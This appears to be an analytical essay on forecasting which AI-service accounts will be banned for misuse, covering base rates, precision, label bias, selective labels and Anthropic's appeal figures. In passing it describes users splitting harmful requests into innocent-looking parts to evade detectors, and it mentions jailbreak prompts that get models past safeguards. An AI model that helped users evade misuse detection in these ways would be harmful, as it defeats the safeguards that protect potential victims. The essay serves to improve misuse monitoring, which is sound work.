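The test should include every account opened in a certain period, so that abuse is as rare in the data as on the real service. The provider should also fix the observation window in advance, for example at the first three sessions. Some accounts will be banned before the window ends. The provider should count these separately, not as successful predictions, because the bans have already happened.

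The provider should split the data by date. It might train a classifier on accounts opened from January to March, using only the bans it had imposed by the end of June, and test the classifier on accounts opened in July. A random split would let the classifier learn about a new fraud from accounts opened in July and then be tested on detecting it in accounts opened in March.

Linked accounts can spoil the test in a similar way. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, requests came from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If half of these were in the training data and half in the test data, the classifier could catch 1,750 accounts by learning to recognise a single operation. The provider should therefore report how many separate operators it caught as well as how many accounts.

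Recent accounts pose another problem, because the provider doesn't know yet whether it will ban them. Suppose it studies 10,000 new accounts and bans 100 of them within 30 days. Another 4,000 are so new that nobody has observed them beyond day 30. The provider follows the remaining 5,900 until day 90 and bans 59 more. Dividing all 159 bans by 10,000 gives 1.59%, but this treats the 4,000 recent accounts as if they had stayed clean for the full 90 days. The usual solution in medical research is the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the chances of surviving each period, using only the accounts observed in that period:

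1 − (9,900/10,000) × (5,841/5,900) ≈ 1.99%.

If recent accounts behave like older ones, the true share banned by day 90 is therefore about a quarter higher than the simple division gives. The uncorrected labels mark some users who will later be banned as innocent, and a classifier trained on them would learn from those errors. The simplest remedy is to wait until every account in the test has been followed for the same length of time, perhaps six months, but the methods of abuse may have changed by then.

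The timing of a flag matters as much as whether it is correct. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built a test around this, with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. They define a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. They then divide recall into three parts:

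recall = ρ(early) + ρ(timed) + ρ(late).

Only ρ(timed), the share with a first flag inside the window, counts as success. Each detector must also flag fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts. The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.95 on harmful tasks that a user had split into parts, but every detector tested was poor at placing its first flag inside the window on those tasks.

A ban forecast needs a different rule for early flags. Pramod and colleagues count a flag before the first harmful act as a mistake, because it interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong. In a forecast, a flag at that point is the aim. Late flags are a failure in both cases, and a provider could measure how late they are with

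share of harm still preventable = harmful outputs after the flag / all harmful outputs.

If an account obtains 40 harmful outputs before its ban, a flag after the second leaves 95% of them preventable, and a flag after the 38th leaves 5%. Both flags add equally to recall. The share of outputs still preventable is also a crude measure, because one output can matter more than the other 39, and an output that supplies the last missing part of a weapon matters more than one that supplies the first.

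To test whether the first sessions are enough, the provider could repeat the forecast after one, three, ten and thirty sessions, keeping the false positive rate the same each time. If recall hardly rises after three sessions, waiting longer gains little, but if it keeps climbing, much of the misuse shows only over time. The provider should separate the results by how long after those sessions the ban came, since the news-site forecasts were weaker when the ban was further away. It could also compare the classifier with a simple count of flagged requests, which might do just as well. People should check a sample of the labels, because not every ban is evidence of misuse.

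### What public conversations can and can't supply

Outside researchers don't have these records, but they have public collections of conversations. *WildChat* (2024) contains a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. At least one of two automated classifiers labelled 10.46% of the users' messages as toxic. *WildChat* also counts how many different people used each of seven well-known jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model past its safeguards. The count evidently required some way to tell users apart, so it may be possible to put one person's conversations in order.

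This makes the collection useful for measuring false alarms, since it shows what people ask for in unstaged conversations, and *Magnet* used it that way. But it includes the people who tried the jailbreak prompts, so it isn't a clean sample of innocent users.

Toxicity is also a poor substitute for misuse. The labels in *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of conversations from several chatbots, cover categories such as insults, obscenity and threats. They would miss a polite request for a fake bank email but might flag a user swearing at a bug in their code. One of the two detectors used in *ShareChat* found toxic user messages in 6.8% of conversations, and the other found them in 9.7%.

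Neither collection is known to record which users a provider later banned, which is the outcome researchers most need. Conversations alone also lack the payment details, login records and links between accounts that proved so useful in Anthropic's cases. A researcher could still use a person's first few *WildChat* conversations to predict whether a misuse classifier would flag that person's later ones. This would be an easy way to test whether early behaviour helps predict later misuse at all, but the labels would come from the classifier and include its mistakes.

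## How does the rarity of misuse change what a flag means?

Cheng and colleagues tested their classifier on equal numbers of future-banned and never-banned users, but serious misuse of an AI service is probably much rarer than even bans on the news sites. A short calculation gives the classifier's precision at any base rate.

Suppose *N* accounts join a service. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. The classifier flags *Nbr* target accounts and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* innocent ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

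precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is the flag, which changes the probability that an account belongs to the target group from *b* to the precision.

### A million new accounts

Suppose a classifier with a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.22 scores a million new accounts. These rates are illustrative, but they would give 74% accuracy in a test with equal numbers of users who were later banned and users who were not, the same as the average accuracy on the news sites.

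| Base rate | Target accounts | Correctly flagged | Missed | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 500,000 | 350,000 | 150,000 | 110,000 | 76% |
| 3.3% | 33,000 | 23,100 | 9,900 | 212,740 | 9.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 219,780 | 0.32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 219,998 | 0.003% |

At CNN's ban rate of 3.3%, about nine out of ten flags are wrong. If only 0.1% of accounts were targets, the classifier would flag 314 innocent accounts for every target it caught. The result at CNN's ban rate changes little with the true-positive rate of 0.64 and false-positive rate of 0.16 implied by the news-site averages, which would make 12% of flags correct.

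In the last three rows, the total number of flags falls only from about 236,000 to 220,000, while the number of target accounts falls from 33,000 to 10. Operators who looked only at the number of flags would have little idea whether they had a large problem or almost none.

It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

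odds after the flag = odds before the flag × *r*/*f*.

For this classifier *r*/*f* is 0.70/0.22, or about 3.2, so a flag always multiplies the odds by about 3.2. If the odds were even before the flag, the account is now a strong suspect. If they were one in a thousand, they are now about three in a thousand, and the account is still almost certainly innocent.

### How low the false positive rate would have to be

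The calculation also works backwards. Half of all flags are right when the classifier flags as many target accounts as innocent ones, so

*f* = *br* / (1 − *b*).

For half of all flags to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, with the same recall of 0.70, the false positive rate must fall to about 0.07%, less than a three-hundredth of 22%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it must fall to 0.0007%, or seven flagged accounts per million innocent ones. A stricter standard, with nine flags in ten being right, would require a false positive rate of about 0.008% at a base rate of 0.1%.

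Raising the threshold to cut the false positive rate to 0.07% would not bring precision to 50%, because recall would fall too. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a recall of 0.70 with a false positive rate of 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of 0.82, which is also the average on the news sites. With those curves, the stricter threshold would give a recall of only about 3%, and precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be 4%.

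Detectors that look for harm in the text itself come much closer. Alfano and colleagues' cybersecurity probe has a stricter setting, chosen to flag at most 1% of the benign sessions in the validation data. At this setting it flagged three of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.09%). GLM-5.3 Flash, a language model used as a text monitor, flagged none.

Zero false alarms in 3,217 sessions is too little evidence to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.07%. Alfano and colleagues point out that a detector with a true rate as high as 0.12% could plausibly have flagged none of those sessions. By the same method, supporting a claim of 0.07% would take about 5,500 innocent sessions without a false alarm, and supporting 0.0007% would take about 550,000. A large provider has that many sessions in an hour, but someone would have to verify that they were innocent.

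The false positive rate also depends heavily on which innocent users are in the test. At the probe's looser setting, it was nearly ten times as high on the main test set, where many benign sessions resembled misuse, as on the ordinary coding sessions. A provider that measured false alarms on people fixing bugs would underestimate how often the detector flags innocent penetration testers.

### How errors add up over many sessions

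So far each account has had one score. If a provider tests every session instead, and the detector flags 5% of innocent sessions independently of one another, the chance that an innocent account has at least one flag after *n* sessions is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which reaches 51% at 14 sessions. Someone who opens a chatbot once a day would get there in two weeks.

A better detector delays the problem without removing it. At the probe's stricter setting, the false-positive rate is 0.09% per session, which gives an innocent account a 1.3% chance of being flagged at least once over 14 sessions. In a million accounts with a base rate of 0.1%, that means about 12,500 flagged innocent accounts, against at most 1,000 flagged target accounts. The risk also grows within a session, since the probe scores every token and, as Alfano and colleagues note, a long session creates more opportunities for a false alert.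 Their longest coding session ran to over a million tokens. Heavy users therefore face a higher risk of a false flag than light users.

One remedy is to require several flags. Suppose the detector flags 5% of an innocent account's sessions and 40% of the sessions of an account used for misuse, since many of that account's sessions are harmless too. The table shows the share of each group that would reach various numbers of flags in 14 sessions, and the precision at a base rate of 0.1%.

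| Flags required | Innocent accounts | Accounts used for misuse | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 15% | 99% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 96% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 72% | 63% |

On paper, requiring five flags instead of one raises precision from 0.2% to 63% and still catches nearly three-quarters of the target accounts.

Requiring repeated flags helps much less with new accounts. An account with three sessions can't have five flags, and it reaches three only if the detector flags every session, which would happen to 6.4% of the accounts used for misuse. Requiring just one flag after three sessions would catch 78% of them, but would also flag 14% of innocent accounts. A provider loses most of the benefit of repetition if it wants to judge first sessions or is looking for a person who needs only one harmful answer.

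The larger problem is that the table assumes flags are independent, while in practice false flags fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles misuse. Suppose that 2% of innocent accounts belong to people such as malware analysts, toxicologists and crime novelists, and that the detector flags 60% of their sessions but only 3.9% of everyone else's, which keeps the overall average at 5%. The share of innocent accounts with five flags in 14 sessions then rises from 0.04% to 2.0%, and precision drops from 63% to 3.5%.

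More than 99% of the wrongly flagged accounts in this example belong to the specialists. Requiring more flags would hardly protect them, because a tenth flag on the same specialist adds almost no information. Evidence of a different kind, such as a verified employer or a stolen payment card, would help more. In the odds formula, a second piece of evidence justifies another multiplication only to the extent that it adds information beyond the first.

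### How common is misuse?

The meaning of a flag depends on the base rate of misuse, and no AI provider seems to have published one for new accounts. No single figure would be possible anyway, because some kinds of rule-breaking are millions of times more common than others.

Fraudulent sign-ups are probably common. The registration detector's results implied that at least 38% of new WeChat accounts were fake. Nobody has published a comparable share for an AI service, but Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year and found nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool, so fraudulent accounts are likely at least a substantial minority of those it removes. Sign-ups from unsupported regions may be common too. If 38% of new accounts were in the target group, even the crude classifier above would be right about two-thirds of the time.

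Grave misuse is rarer. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the largest published count of this kind, listing 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation in January to June 2026. OpenAI sent them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, so this is roughly one report for every 7,100 weekly users.

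Referrals to the police are far rarer. OpenAI made more than 200 over possible violence in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company's announcement gave no user count, but a day before the quarter ended, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. That makes about one referral for every six million weekly users.

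| What somebody counted | Rough frequency | Precision if this were the base rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Fake accounts among WeChat registrations | At least 38% | 66% |
| Users banned on CNN | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI's child-safety reports, six months | 1 per 7,100 weekly users | 0.04% |
| OpenAI's police referrals, three months | 1 per 6 million weekly users | 0.00005% |

The last column again uses a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.22. The bottom two rows give only a sense of scale, because neither count measures how many people misuse ChatGPT. One person can cause several reports, and more people use ChatGPT over several months than in any one week.

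Referrals are an especially poor measure of prevalence, because each one records a decision by OpenAI. According to Rijo, OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A user can fantasise about murder for weeks and never meet that standard. OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account when it banned it, so a count of referrals would have missed one of the worst known cases. If OpenAI hired more reviewers or relaxed the standard, the count would rise even if users behaved the same.

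A referral may also concern someone who would never have hurt anybody. Rijo recounts one of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as evidence that its referrals work. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the charge and objects that investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The case may be a prevented murder or a false alarm, and outsiders can't tell which from a total of "over 200". Those dates also mean he was arrested in June, so his referral can't be one of the 200.

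OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but Rijo notes that the company has not promised to include account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several of these. Such chats are presumably much more common than referrals, and a count of them would indicate how much violent fixation falls below the threshold for calling the police, although it would include only the chats that a detector noticed.

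Ban totals have the same defect, and they also count accounts rather than people or operations. The pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts belonged to one campaign. In its February 2026 threat report, OpenAI describes banning a single ChatGPT account, linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose activity revealed an entire covert influence operation. In a ban total, the campaign counts thousands of times as much as the influence operation. OpenAI adds that such actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each provider then sees only part of an operation, and adding the providers' totals would count some operations twice.

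The direct way to measure prevalence is to have people carefully examine a random sample of accounts. This works for common breaches. But if a breach occurs in only 1 in 100,000 accounts, reviewers would need to examine about 300,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of finding even one case, assuming they recognised it. Nobody is likely to do this, so the base rate of the most serious misuse will probably remain a guess.

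### What a ranked list can still do

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful if it is only used to decide which accounts people review first. Radiologists and tax inspectors work this way. Tax inspectors expect the returns they select for a closer look to contain more fraud than a random sample, even if most of them are not fraudulent.

The table uses the same million new accounts, with a base rate of 0.1%, and the same bell curves, with an AUC of 0.82. It assumes that reviewers need ten minutes per account and recognise every target account they read.

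| Accounts read | Target accounts found | Accounts read per find | Hours of work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 at random | 1 | 1,000 | 167 |
| The top 1,035 | 36 | 28 | 173 |
| The top 10,142 | 152 | 67 | 1,690 |
| All 220,480 flagged at the original threshold | 700 | 315 | 36,700 |

Reading everything the original classifier flags would take about twenty people a year, which is far too much work to find 700 target accounts. But one person could read the top 1,035 accounts in about a month and find 36 target accounts, while a month of reading at random would find one. Although precision is only 3.5%, the list makes the reviewer about 35 times as productive. However, the reviewer still misses 964 of the 1,000 target accounts and reads the conversations of 999 innocent people.

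These figures are sensitive to the shape of the curves at the top end, where real scores rarely follow a normal distribution. On the news sites, flags on the highest-scoring accounts might well be more accurate than these figures suggest, but those accounts would mostly belong to people whose posts moderators were already deleting.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so Bayes' rule applies to them as well as to software. If a reviewer correctly recognises 90% of the target accounts on the short list of 1,035 and wrongly condemns 5% of the innocent ones, they will pick out about 33 target accounts and 50 innocent ones. Most of the accounts they confirm would be innocent, even if they carefully read every conversation. Forecasting makes this worse, because a reviewer who reads an account's first sessions can only recognise misuse that is already visible there.

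If 1 in 100,000 accounts is a target for misuse review, the top thousand accounts out of a million would contain 0.36 targets on average. About 70% of the time, the reviewer would spend a month on a list that contains none. The review could still be worthwhile if the occasional find is someone planning an attack, provided that the plan shows in the first few sessions.

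## How reliable is a ban as evidence of misuse?

Every precision figure so far depends on knowing which accounts really belong to the target group, but a provider training a ban predictor knows only which accounts it has banned.

A ban is the last step in a chain. Something brings an account to the provider's attention, a person or a program decides that the account has broken a rule, and the provider chooses a ban over a milder response. The chain often starts with software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from the company's own Claude models, each of which checks conversations for one kind of violation. At the other end, Anthropic may warn or suspend a user instead of banning them. For an account that someone does use for misuse, the chance of a ban is therefore

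P(ban) = P(noticed) × P(judged a breach, if noticed) × P(banned and not just warned, if judged a breach).

If these chances were 50%, 80% and 50%, their product would be 20%, so four in five of these accounts would be labeled "not banned" in the training data.

### Four faults in the label

Some bans are mistakes. On its status page, OpenAI acknowledged that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the notice on a site that tracks outages, dates the issue to 5 June 2026 and shows that OpenAI resolved it in under three hours. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners, but its notice did not give the cause or the number of users affected. The accounts were suspended rather than banned, so the mistake did little lasting damage, but a list of disabled accounts copied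 that afternoon would have included the errors. Mistakes that affect many accounts at once are probably the easiest to notice, since only one person complains after a single wrongful ban.

There are many such complaints, and they are hard to assess. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes a developer whose paid Claude plan stopped working on 3 October without warning. Anthropic rejected the appeal, giving the reason as "violating the usage policy" without citing a specific rule. Another user reportedly lost an account 15 minutes after opening it, before sending any messages. That ban might have been correct, since sign-up data can expose a fraudulent account, but a classifier that reads first sessions could not learn from it because the account had no sessions.

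Ban records also miss misuse that nobody has caught. Anthropic estimated in a stock-market filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers revenue from before Anthropic limited or ended their access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts the company's total revenue for those months at $33.2 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of them broke commercial terms and may have harmed nobody, but a training set compiled before Anthropic acted would have labeled all of them innocent. Anthropic expects that better monitoring may uncover more.

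A clean record can also mean that the detector was off. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Presumably nearly all of them were doing their jobs, but the lack of flags is no evidence of that.

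Other bans are correct but have nothing to do with misuse, such as those for signing up from an unsupported region. People can also lose access because of what somebody else did. According to Anthropic's help page on appeals, the company may put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing.

The reason for a ban can be unclear, as it was when Russian users of Claude reported losing their accounts in October 2026. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported that users began losing access on 1 October, and that Anthropic's letters mentioned suspicious signals of a rule breach. One banned user had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Later that month, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) described complaints from people who had lost access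 after verifying their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which noted that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause. If nationality was the cause, these bans are not evidence of what anyone asked Claude to do, but a classifier trained on them might still learn to treat messages in Russian as a warning sign.

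Finally, the rules change. A new version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reported that it targets people who repeatedly abuse Claude. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) described another new prohibition, on networks of fake websites meant to influence search results and AI answers. The policy also lifted the blanket ban on political campaigns using Claude for personalised vote targeting. A campaign worker who did this in October broke a rule, but one who did it in December may not have. If the provider trains a classifier on both accounts, it gives the classifier contradictory examples.

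New detectors, like new rules, can change who gets banned. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and 2,018 of them came from a classifier that recognises abuse images missing from the databases of known material. A year earlier, the company described only a check against those databases, so someone who uploaded new material in early 2025 could easily have kept a clean record. Moderators' standards also change over time, as the apparent fall in their tolerance on the news sites suggests.

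### How a classifier learns to copy the old detector

Suppose people use 200 of a service's 10,000 accounts to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Half of them ask for it openly, and the other half split the job into innocent-looking pieces. The provider's old detector searches for the word "ransomware". It leads reviewers to 90 of the 100 open requesters and to some students on security courses, 10 of whom the reviewers ban by mistake. It misses everyone who split the job.

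The provider now has 100 bans and trains a new classifier on them. The most accurate classifier by these labels flags exactly the accounts the provider has already banned. The table compares that classifier with an imaginary one that flags all 200 ransomware builders and nobody else.

| Classifier | Recall, judged by bans | Precision, judged by bans | True recall | True precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
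| Copy of the old system | 100% | 100% | 45% | 90% |
| Perfect detector of misuse | 90% | 45% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect detector looks much worse when judged by past bans. The 110 people it flags whom the provider never caught all count as false alarms, and the 10 students it correctly leaves alone count as misses. A provider that chose a detector from the two columns judged by bans would discard the perfect one.

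The error then repeats. The provider uses the copy, bans the people it flags, and adds those bans to the next training set, which again contains nobody who split the job. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) makes the general point that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve. Testing on new accounts doesn't solve this if the old system labelled those accounts too.

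More data about each account may not help either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that adding information to a risk score can make it worse, contrary to a common view. For example, suppose a score meant to predict crime is trained on arrests. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so adding a person's neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest but can worsen predictions of crime. A user's country could have the same effect on an AI service, because some bans enforce the rule on supported regions, while country may be only weakly related to misuse. Leaving country out would then make the classifier less accurate at predicting bans but better at finding misuse.

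### When outcomes are known only for some accounts

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar difficulty in bail decisions. A judge can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the defendant is released. The known outcomes therefore come from defendants whom judges thought safe enough to release, not from a random sample.

An AI provider has this problem both before and after a ban. Reviewers usually examine an account only if something has flagged it, so when an unflagged account hasn't been banned, that usually means only that nobody has reviewed it. After a ban, the provider can't observe what the user would have gone on to do with the account, so it can't check whether the ban prevented any harm.

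Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If cases reach judges more or less at random, a lenient judge releases many people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their outcomes are on record. The researchers used an algorithm to choose the riskiest of the people the lenient judge had released, counted them as jailed until the share jailed matched the strict judge's, and then compared the results. A provider could do something similar by assigning flagged accounts to reviewers at random and following the ones that lenient reviewers leave open. This would provide no information about accounts that no detector flags, since reviewers never see them.

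*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explores another partial remedy. If experts almost always make the same decision about a type of case, a classifier can treat that decision as the outcome. That seems reasonable when someone asks for ransomware together with a ransom note. But reviewers who follow the same guidelines can all make the same mistake.

For the accounts that nobody has examined, a better approach is to stop calling them innocent. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) surveys methods for training a classifier on some confirmed cases and a large group of unknowns. Let *y* = 1 if an account truly belongs to someone who misuses the service, and *s* = 1 if the provider has banned it for that. The simplest assumption is that every such account has the same chance *c* of a ban, whatever it looks like. For accounts with features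 *x*,

P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *c* × P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

If *c* is 0.2 and the provider bans 4% of the accounts with certain features, then 20% of them are misusing the service. Under this assumption, a classifier trained on bans gives probabilities of misuse that are one fifth of the true values, but it still ranks the accounts correctly.

The assumption is hard to believe here, because detectors catch clumsy people more often than careful ones. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) therefore lets the chance of being caught depend on the features:

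P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *e*(*x*) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

Uneven detection can reverse the risk ranking of two groups of accounts. Suppose 30% of accounts that make blunt requests are misusing the service and the provider catches 80% of the misusers, so it bans 24% of the group. Suppose also that 60% of accounts that split their requests in a certain way are misusing the service, but the provider catches only 10% of the misusers, so it bans 6% of the group. A classifier trained on bans would rate the first group as four times as risky as the second, when it is half as risky.

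The provider could calculate the misuse rate by dividing the ban rate by *e*(*x*) if it knew *e*(*x*), but it can't determine *e*(*x*) from bans alone. A ban rate of 6% could mean that 60% of a group misuse the service and the provider catches one in ten of them, or that 6% misuse it and the provider catches them all. Both formulas also assume that every ban for misuse is correct.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures can and can't tell us

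Appeals might provide a check on wrongful bans, because they lead to a second decision. The table combines figures from Anthropic's reports of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
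| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained either change. It may have changed what it counts, since its two reports from 2025 mention only violations of the usage policy, while the two from 2026 add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. But that can't fully explain the increases, because the broader description already applied to the second half of 2025, when bans totaled 1.45 million.

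Tougher enforcement of the region rules may explain part of the rise. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes wider detection and account closures after reports that Chinese companies had accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs. Anthropic also told investors that it had expanded its enforcement systems in August and September 2026, too late to affect these figures. Without a breakdown by reason, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million bans were for misuse.

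The share of bans that led to an appeal stayed almost the same, at 3.6% and then 3.5%, which doesn't fit well with another possible explanation, mass closures of fake accounts. People who run thousands of disposable accounts have little reason to appeal each ban, so mass closures should have lowered that share. The operators may appeal in bulk, or many of the newly banned users may have been ordinary people.

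The low success rate of appeals against Anthropic's bans can't show whether the bans were right. Reviewers would reject nine appeals in ten if nine in ten bans were right, but also if they barely read the appeals. The rate therefore doesn't support the claim in 凤凰网's article that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than let one offender through.

Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is the false positive rate. Calculating that would require the number of innocent accounts that Anthropic bans and the number it leaves alone, and Anthropic publishes neither. The share of bans that it overturns is closer to a measure of precision, but a poor one. Some innocent people never appeal, and reviewers may wrongly reject some who do. Anthropic might also reinstate a user who did break a rule. Appeals in one half-year can concern bans from the previous one, and one user in 凤凰网's article appealed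 three times, which may count as three appeals.

The estimated number of wrongful bans depends heavily on how many users who didn't appeal were innocent. If the only mistakes were the bans Anthropic overturned, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as Anthropic found for those who did, 10.6% of all bans were mistakes, or about 1.2 million. With 100 million innocent accounts on the service, a figure chosen only for illustration, the false positive rate would be 0.04% in the first case and 1.2% in the second. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. But if reviewers reject many valid appeals, even 1.2 million could be too low.

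Bans could still be used to train a classifier if one in ten were wrong. Facebook's low-cost labels for abusive accounts were nearly that unreliable but still useful. The bigger problem is that accounts are banned for an unknown mix of reasons, so a ban that Anthropic would uphold on every appeal may have nothing to do with misuse.

### Why outsiders can't check

Outsiders can often check forum moderators' decisions. Comments and the quarrels around them are usually public, at least until a moderator deletes them, so people who saw the thread can argue about whether a ban was fair. Researchers can also ask strangers to rate the posts again, as Cheng and colleagues did. Forums aren't completely open, though, and that study relied on Disqus for its record of deletions and bans.

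Other users can't see a person's conversation with Claude or ChatGPT. The provider has good reasons not to publish it, even to defend itself against an unfair accusation. A banned user can publish it, but chooses which parts to show. The developer in 凤凰网's article wrote a detailed public account of the appeal, but readers still can't tell whether the ban was a mistake, because Anthropic never identified the request or the rule behind it.

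The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to publish data on its content moderation. The report covers only the parts of the Claude.ai website that fall under the Act, and its totals can't show whether any single decision was right. An independent auditor could judge that from a sample of conversations, but would have to read private chats.

### Better labels and what they cost

The easiest way to make bans more reliable as evidence is to record why each one happened. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations for medical data, advises documenting who chose the labels and how they produced them, and marking labels that depended on an individual's discretion. For a ban, the record could include the rule and its date, the detector that flagged the account, whether a person reviewed it, and the result of any appeal. It should also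 identify accounts that the provider closed only because they were linked to another banned account, since the evidence of misuse comes from that other account.

The provider could then train separate classifiers for fraud, violations of the region rules, and each serious kind of misuse. It could also relabel old cases after a rule change if it still has the conversations. But each classifier would have fewer examples to learn from, and there may be too few examples of the most serious misuse to train one at all.

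The recorded reason for a ban can be wrong, so a second reviewer should judge a sample of cases without knowing what the first one decided. The sample should include accounts that nobody flagged, because a reviewer who knows that every account was flagged may agree with the ban for that reason alone.

Agreement between the two reviewers is easy to overrate. If each of them upholds 90% of bans, they will agree on 82% of cases even if they decide at random, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

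κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the reviewers agree on 88% of cases, κ is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33, so they achieve only a third of the possible improvement over chance. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove them right. For example, two reviewers could agree about a request for a network scan when neither has seen the contract that would show whether the user had permission.

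Reviewing bans a second time can't reveal misuse that the provider missed. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that nobody can detect biased labels from ordinary records alone, and suggests studying part of the data more closely or comparing the labels with another sign of the same outcome. An AI provider could have people read a random sample of accounts that no detector has flagged, or compare its bans with complaints from fraud victims or banks' reports of stolen cards.

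Suppose a provider has correctly banned 1,000 accounts for misuse and has a million unflagged ones. Reviewers read 2,000 of the unflagged accounts, chosen at random, and find four cases of misuse. That suggests about 2,000 missed cases overall, so the provider has caught about a third. The estimate is very rough because it rests on four cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 550 to 5,100 missed cases, so the provider may have caught anywhere from 16% to 65%. Still, the provider couldn't make even this estimate from bans alone, and with a larger audit it could estimate *e*(*x*) for different kinds of account.

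Reviewers read the conversations of 1,996 people who had done nothing wrong and had given the provider no reason to suspect them. Some of them will have asked about an illness, a divorce or a crime committed against them. A user might accept a person reading their chat after an alarming request, but still object to being picked at random.

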